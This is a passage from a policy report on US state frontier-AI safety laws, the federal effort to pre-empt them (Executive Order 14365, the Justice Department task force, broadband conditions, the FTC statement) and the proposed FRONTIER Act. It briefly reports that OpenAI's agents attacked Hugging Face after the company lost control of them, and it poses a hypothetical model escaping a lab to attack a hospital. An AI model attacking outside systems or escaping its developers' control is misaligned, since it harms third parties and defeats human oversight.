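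In Utah, supporters of regulation also spent money, but far less. Encode AI gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia, which is unlikely to explain his 39-point win in the state Senate primary.

Spending also doesn't clearly show what a donor thinks of a particular frontier bill. Meta and Google have many other interests in state law, including chatbots and data centres. Brockman helped fund the campaign against Bores, yet OpenAI, where he is president, has praised New York's amended law as part of a common national approach. He may have objected to the stricter original bill, or to what Bores might do in Congress.

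### Why endorsements and spending reveal little about safety

OpenAI and Anthropic may have supported SB 315 because they thought it would reduce catastrophic risk, because it required little that they were not already doing, or because it might prevent a stricter law. Opposition is just as ambiguous. NetChoice and CCIA would probably oppose an expensive audit whether or not it made models safer, because their members would bear the costs.

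A change in conduct would be much better evidence than a published framework. For example, a company might find a dangerous capability through a test it would not otherwise have run, or delay a release because of its legal commitments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, less than two months after the company published its framework. The attack shows that a developer can have a detailed public framework and still lose control of its systems, though the framework may have prevented other incidents.

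## Federal executive pressure on state AI laws

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but he can direct federal agencies to sue the state, attach conditions to some federal grants, or interpret existing federal law in a way that conflicts with the state's rules. President Trump ordered all three in December 2025. A year later the agencies had carried out only part of the order, and no reported lawsuit targets the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

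### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register, argues that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. It also claims that states are forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. The only law it names is Colorado's, which banned algorithmic discrimination.

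| Part of the order | Deadline | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; merged into a broader task force in October |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late April; officials had still not named the affected states in September |
| Notice denying some broadband money to the listed states | 11 March 2026 | Not issued as of 30 September |
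| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list appears | Waiting on the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on laws that alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; comments closed on 31 July |
| Proposal to Congress for a law displacing state AI laws | None | White House framework published in March |

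The order does not define "onerous". It directs the Commerce Department to list, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The disclosure category comes closest to the California template, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

The FCC proceeding could affect frontier laws even more. The FCC would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that displaces conflicting state laws, and SB 53 covers much the same subject matter. But the proceeding's deadline depends on the Commerce list, so the delay in publishing that list has held up two parts of the order. The FCC would also have to show that its authority over communications extends to AI models, which is far from obvious.

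The order's exceptions cover child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. They do not mention catastrophic risk, though officials may add other topics. The exceptions apply only to the law that the White House was to propose to Congress, so the Justice Department could still sue over a state's child safety law.

### The litigation task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force one day before the deadline. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The memo names no state or law as a target.

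The Justice Department has since supported at least two lawsuits against state laws, both brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. In August it filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest gives the court the government's view without making it a party to the case. Neither state's law concerns catastrophic risk.

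Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, folded the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026) reports that the new body took over the old one's staff and open matters. Its role is much wider and includes coordinating criminal cases against foreign states, criminal organizations and companies that misuse advanced AI. It also coordinates the department's civil suits on the subject, so it could still sue a state, but officials who once dealt only with state laws now have many other priorities.

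A private complaint against one of the three states' frontier laws might have gone unnoticed, but a challenge by the Justice Department or a leading developer would almost certainly have made the news.

### Broadband money

The financial threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending fast internet service. About $21 billion remains after the states planned their networks. States had expected to spend much of it on related purposes such as job training and telehealth. The order would deny this money, which officials call non-deployment funds, to states with listed laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

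All states are still waiting for federal guidance on their leftover BEAD broadband funds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that it would come within a couple of months, and his broadband chief, Arielle Roth, later promised it for the summer. On 3 September her agency, NTIA, announced a new round of construction projects but postponed guidance on other uses of the money. In that guidance, NTIA must also specify which states are ineligible for the funds because of their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, including two Republicans, complained on 30 September about the delay.

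About $209 million of Illinois's $1.04 billion federal broadband allocation could be at risk. The Commerce Department approved the state's plan to spend the other $831 million on 25 August, seven weeks after Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved*. The approval does not show that officials no longer objected to the AI law, because the order does not threaten construction money. Illinois was the last state to win approval, but Roth had attributed the delay to the plan's cost at a hearing in June, before SB 315 became law.

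The condition has therefore not yet left states with frontier laws worse off than states without them. It could still discourage legislators, who cannot know in advance which laws the Commerce Department will call onerous. The order also calls for agencies to consider conditions on other discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable law might then have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

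### The Colorado suits

Colorado provides the nearest thing to a court test, although its law differed greatly from SB 53. The 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems used in decisions such as those on mortgages, college admissions and hiring, regardless of how much computing power went into a model. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

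xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department joined on 24 April with a complaint based on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It objected that the act pushed companies to discriminate by race and sex, and that it exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity. This appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order, Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) noted.

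The court never ruled on these arguments. All the parties, including Colorado's attorney general, asked it to suspend the deadlines, and on 27 April a magistrate judge barred enforcement until 14 days after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. As Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains, the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the yearly impact assessments. It relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of decisions.

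The case remains open. Colorado adopted final rules under the new act in November, which gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The state cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on such a motion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's original claims moot.

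A federal win on the original complaint would have posed little threat to SB 53. The California template does not require companies to treat groups of people differently or exempt diversity programmes, so the equal protection argument does not apply to it. A challenge to a frontier law would need other grounds, and the executive order contains three possible ones.

### Conflict with federal law

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers, so the administration has looked for conflicts between state AI laws and older federal laws. The most developed attempt is the FTC's proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026, which relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

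The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another aim deceives them, even if it does so to obey a state law. A state law that requires such steering would then require what federal law forbids. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's act as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then, Colorado had repealed the act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

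Suppose Alder, the largest of the three invented companies, trains its model to refuse to help culture a dangerous pathogen. SB 53 did not dictate that refusal, since Alder chose its own safeguards. Alder also disclosed the safeguard in its published safety framework. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the FTC does not object in its proposal to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. Deception would be hard to find here, and without it there is no conflict under the FTC's theory. The theory might apply more strongly to a law that specified what Alder's model must say.

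Critics also dispute the FTC's authority. EPIC (2026) told the agency on 31 July that it "lacks authority to preempt state laws" and had failed to show how obeying such a law deceives anyone. A joint comment from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and other groups argued that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place. It added that the proposal itself violates the First Amendment because a federal agency would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

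The FTC can reply that it is only describing an existing conflict between Section 5 and some state laws. This partly answers the objection, because a federal statute can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress never mentioned AI. But a policy statement cannot create the conflict. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the document as guidance rather than a rule, and a judge would have to find the conflict independently.

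### Burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or excessively burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states had to change their methods or lose Californian customers. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that frontier AI is different because a farmer can build separate pens for the Californian market, whereas training a second frontier model for one state could cost a billion dollars. Any change that California forces on a model would therefore reach the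 whole country.

This argument fits a law that controls how companies train or release models. It could have been used against the deployment ban in New York's first text and the shutdown capability required by California's vetoed SB 1047. The California template mostly requires documents, which Alder can send to Sacramento without training another model. Legislators weakened these laws by removing the stricter duties, but also made them easier to defend in court.

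A challenger could instead claim that the costs clearly outweigh the local benefits, a comparison that courts call Pike balancing. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) made this case against proposals in California and New York. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and they wrote before California finished SB 53 and New York replaced its first text. The cost argument is harder to make against the later texts, since several leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily and the heaviest duties fall only on large companies. But the benefits are also uncertain, because nobody can yet show that publishing a framework has prevented a catastrophe. Illinois's yearly audit would be a better target than SB 53 because it adds to the costs.

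Two states' laws would contradict each other only if one forbade what the other required. Different reporting deadlines do not create a contradiction either, since Alder could meet the shortest one everywhere.

The template is more vulnerable where it covers events in other states. If Alder were based in Texas and used an unreleased model only in its Texas laboratory, California would still require summaries of the risks. The American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, points out in a memo that the pork decision left open whether a state may regulate conduct entirely outside its borders, particularly if that conduct neither causes nor is meant to cause harm within the state. California could plausibly answer that a model that escapes from a laboratory in Texas may attack a hospital in Los Angeles, but no court has considered that argument.

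### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. Courts generally allow states to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but are stricter when a state requires a company to give opinions on disputed subjects. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

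Parts of the California template are safe on this view because they require Alder to disclose facts, such as a model's release date or the theft of its weights. A safety framework is a harder case, because Alder must say which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it judges the remaining risk. A challenger could argue that these are opinions on a disputed scientific question. The state could reply that they are statements about Alder's own product and procedures, that Alder chooses their content, and that they concern physical danger rather than political controversy.

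This is probably the strongest of the three arguments against SB 53, because the law's central duty is to publish. Even if it succeeded, a court could block only that duty and leave in force the law's whistleblower protections and its requirement to report confidentially to state officials, since neither makes a company take a public position.

Someone must also be willing to make this argument in court. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's law and already publish frameworks, so they would look inconsistent if they sued. xAI has been more willing to fight states in court, and it develops models large enough for SB 53 to cover.

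### The turn towards frontier safeguards

In June 2026, a presidential order set up voluntary testing of frontier models. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal safety controls, dedicated safety teams, independent outside evaluation and board oversight, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). The accord goes further than SB 53 on outside evaluation, but it is voluntary, so companies can't be fined for breaking it.

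The administration had thus accepted that frontier models need safeguards, which makes it harder to argue that a state law requiring them serves no purpose. It has shown little sign of accepting the states' role. The Justice Department's October memo still seeks to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), and Blanche kept the old task force's cases open. Stephen Weiss, one of the new group's leaders, said the department would press companies to maintain safeguards and strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks. Those aims are close to SB 53's, but he was describing a federal role.

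State legislators who support a bill can argue that companies already agreed to most of its contents in the accord, while opponents can argue that those promises make a law unnecessary. Few legislatures have met since September, so the administration has had few chances to show whether it would now treat a bill like Utah's differently.

### Did federal action change what states did?

| Federal act | State legislation around the same time |
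|---|---|
| 11 December 2025: executive order | Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December; legislators in four states introduced frontier bills in January |
| 12 February 2026: memo against Utah's HB 286 | The Utah House had halted the bill on 5 February and never returned to it |
| March: White House legislative framework | Michigan's and one of Illinois's bills went back to committees; Hochul signed New York's amendment |
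| 24 April: Justice Department joins the Colorado suit | Colorado replaced its law on 14 May; the Illinois House passed SB 315 on 27 May |
| 1 July: FTC proposal | Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July; the Massachusetts Senate passed its frontier section on 24 July |
| 29 September: White House accord | Massachusetts negotiators were still discussing the section on 16 November |

Colorado began rewriting its law before either suit was filed. The governor's working group published its plan for a narrower law on 17 March, and the state replaced the law three weeks after the Justice Department sued. The suits may have hastened the rewrite. National Law Review attributes it partly to pressure from the administration, which may be right, since the executive order had singled out Colorado in December. Governor Polis also had his own reasons. He expressed reservations when he signed the original act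 in 2024 and later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

The setbacks in March also have other explanations. Michigan's bill was in gridlock months before the order, and Illinois's HB 4705 was sent back under a rule about missed deadlines.

The successes do not prove that federal pressure failed, either. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that Illinois and some other states were pressing ahead six months after the order. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) found that state activity on AI sped up between May and August. Many bills become law around the end of a session regardless of federal action, so part of that increase is seasonal. If a legislator decided in January not to introduce a bill for fear of losing broadband money, no record of bills would show that decision.

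There is clearer evidence that the administration influenced legislators by contacting them directly than through anything in the executive order. In Utah, the Republican Speaker publicly cited the administration's concerns about HB 286 while the bill was still on hold. Illinois's Democratic leaders passed SB 315 while the order was in force, the task force was at work, and the broadband money was undecided.

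## Bills in Congress that would displace or keep state frontier laws

A federal statute would be the surest way to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Congress has not passed one. Republicans first proposed a ten-year ban on all state AI laws. By July 2026, the leading House bill would instead have replaced state frontier laws with similar federal rules. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, proposed letting stricter state laws stay in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which helps her version in the House but does not guarantee that the president would sign it.

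### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

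After that vote, House Republicans tried and failed in December 2025 to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. The next plan, described in PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, was to add it to a package of children's online safety bills. Supporters kept pairing preemption with more popular legislation, which suggests they doubted it could pass alone.

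In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection" the same day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the three states' frontier laws to be "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption. In place of those laws, the draft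 would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks.

Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

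The sponsors then split the package. Eleven bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill in late November.

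### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put much of the California template into federal law and add to it. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, but it defines a large frontier developer as one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Like Representative Cusack's amendment in Massachusetts, this definition would cover a well-funded laboratory with few products.

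Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California lets companies choose their own thresholds and precautions.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate and to report at least every six months. Illinois's law does not require such a judgement.

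Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, including a theft of model weights or a loss of control that injured nobody. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and to sue under the federal act. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

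Some advocates of state laws welcomed the bill. In *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expects it to be difficult to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI calls it "meaningfully better" than the June draft. A sponsor's press release is a poor guide to overall opinion, but Calvin's praise is notable because Encode campaigned for state laws that the bill would displace.

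### Section 9(b) and its exceptions

Section 9(b) would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including test results;
- audits and other outside checks of that work;
- reports of safety incidents to government.

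States could still do the following:

- enforce general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the businesses and people that use AI systems, as long as they impose no duties on developers about building or releasing models;
- protect minors from harm arising from the use of AI;
- set rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. California could argue that its duties are not new because they predate the federal act, or that a state duty is new only if it goes beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office suggests otherwise, since it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. But the summary is not part of the bill, so a judge might give it little weight.

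Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so it would displace state laws until Congress changed it. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but that time limit comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act would displace fewer state laws than that draft.

State duties could also end before the federal ones began. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement from that day, assuming that "new" covers existing laws, but the federal requirement would not start until 1 March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to set up a system to receive incident reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal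 replacements were ready.

Section 9 could also leave some companies with no reporting duty. Cedar, the invented developer whose largest model took 10^25 operations, would not have to report incidents under the federal act. Yet Section 9 covers incidents involving any "AI model", so a state could not require Cedar to report the theft of its weights either, except under a general law or one that protects minors. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill allows the computing threshold to be raised but not lowered.

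### Illinois's audit and a new Utah bill

Section 9(b) would bar Illinois's yearly outside audit, and none of the exceptions applies. The audit requirement applies specifically to AI developers, concerns how they manage catastrophic risk, and is unrelated to minors or state purchasing.

The federal audit would replace much of Illinois's. Both assess whether a company has "substantially complied", and both require an assessment of its internal controls and a redacted public report. Unlike Illinois's audit, the federal one would cover only the safety framework. If Congress passed the bill during 2027, the federal requirement would start up to a year after Illinois's, which begins in January 2028.

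Section 9(b) would block the catastrophic-risk rules in a reintroduced HB 286. Utah could not require the public safety plan, reports of catastrophic-risk incidents, or an outside audit of how developers manage those risks, which Utah lawmakers are considering adding.

The child protection plan and reports of incidents that harm children would survive, because the exception for minors, unlike the one for users of AI, does not forbid duties on developers. HB 286 keeps its two plans separate, so a court could easily strike one and leave the other. Nebraska's LB 1083 combined them in a single plan, which would have been harder to divide.

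Utah's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because Section 9 covers disclosures and reports by developers, not lawsuits by employees whom a developer has punished. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, although the June draft included such protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### What a federal floor would change

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would use floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in place. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. She had not released the full text by 29 November. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

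If the rest of the July text stayed the same, neither Illinois's law nor the federal act would be more protective on every point:

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text | More protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that need an audit | More than $500 million in revenue in a year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Depends on the company |
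| What the yearly audit covers | Framework, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and misleading statements | Framework | Illinois |
| Outside judgement of whether precautions are adequate | None | At least every six months, for the very largest developers | Federal |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | Equal |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Not reportable | Reportable | Federal |
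| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | Depends on how long the violation lasts |

A dispute would probably arise over how much of each law to compare. If a company refused to let its Illinois auditor examine its transparency reports, it could argue that the federal act as a whole protects the public better and therefore displaces the entire Illinois law. Illinois could reply that a court should compare only the two audit rules, and that its own covers more. Both arguments are reasonable unless Congress specifies how to compare the laws.

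The answer may also vary by company. For a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years, Illinois's rule is more protective, because it would require an audit and the federal act would not. A laboratory that spent $2 billion over the same period but had $60 million in revenue would need the federal audit but not Illinois's.

News reports also differ on what the revision would do to state rules that match federal ones. Broadband Breakfast says it would keep state laws that are "more protective", while Politico says it would displace only less stringent ones. Illinois's 72-hour deadline is the same as the federal deadline, so it would be displaced under the first description but survive under the second. If it survived, Alder might have to report the same incident to both governments, but Illinois officials would not depend on the federal government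 for the information.

Congress would also have to choose who decides whether federal law displaces a particular state law. If the Commerce Department ruled on each state law in advance, companies would know which rules applied, but an administration hostile to state regulation could reject most of them. If judges decided, companies might wait years for an answer, and courts in different parts of the country could disagree.

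A federal floor would still displace the 15-day deadline for incident reports in Utah's HB 286, because the federal deadline is shorter. The public safety plan would survive only if Utah made it more demanding than the federal framework, and a carefully designed audit might also survive. Copying California's law is now an advantage for states, but under a federal floor it would therefore gain them little, while a law that went further could still change what developers do.

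### The arguments over a single national rule

The trade group CCIA wants companies to follow one standard in all 50 states. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington conference on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. According to Keith, he also warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states.

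His main example was online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they may collect to do so. Such a conflict would be a problem, but the frontier laws do not create it, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate age verification for AI systems. The three frontier laws are also largely alike and exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

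CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what three frontier laws cost.

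The administration argues for uniform, light regulation, and some members of Congress also cite competition with China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the country should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also praised the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Jay Obernolte's office. A single national rule would not have to be weak, and the July bill would have been stricter than California's law in several ways. CCIA was not among the nine organizations whose praise for it Trahan's office published.

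EPIC prefers a federal floor. Its president, Alan Butler, argued at the December conference that Congress should match the strongest protections in state law. A strong enough federal law would set a common standard, and courts could resolve direct conflicts as they do now. States would have less reason to add their own rules, which would partly address the industry's complaint. But a floor cannot guarantee uniform rules, because any state could still go further.

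A floor has support from Democrats and at least one Republican. In December 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor that Congress should set a national base standard and "allow states that want to go further to do so".

Fiefia would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 divides the subjects in nearly the same way. He calls states "laboratories of democracy" and says they stepped in because Congress did not act. His view is in some tension with his own bill, half of which concerns catastrophic risk, unless he means Utah's rules to apply only until Congress passes its own.

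Broadband Breakfast reports that the 203 state legislators who signed the letter of 16 June against the three-year freeze warned that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their concern is plausible because the line between developing a model and using it is unclear. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then claim that the state was regulating development. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by listing the subjects it covers and protecting laws on minors. The legislators wrote their letter five weeks before the act was introduced, so it does not address the act.

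### What the November elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to results that Lau and colleagues published on 1 December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will die, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

A broad moratorium is now very unlikely to pass. It failed while Republicans controlled both chambers, and their leaders will no longer decide which bills reach the floor. Republicans could still try to attach one to year-end legislation before January, but that approach has failed before. A three-year freeze like the one in the June draft is also unlikely, given the objections from Lieu and other Democrats.

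The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause is also less likely to pass now. It was a compromise for a Republican House, and Trahan no longer needs Obernolte's agreement to get a bill through the chamber. Roy, a Republican critic of preemption, is leaving the House, but his departure matters much less than the change in party control. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports that he gave up his seat to run unsuccessfully for Texas attorney general.

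Trahan's floor has gained the most. It can pass the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so it would need four Republicans there even if every Democrat supported it. The president, who has asked for a minimally burdensome standard, could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, about 31 Republican representatives.

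House Democrats have not settled who will lead on AI, either. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority, according to Lau and colleagues. A dispute over jurisdiction could delay a bill that most of the party supports.

Speakers at the December conference did not expect quick action. Butler did not think a bill would become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Utah's legislators will therefore almost certainly have to decide on Fiefia's new bill before they know what Congress will allow.
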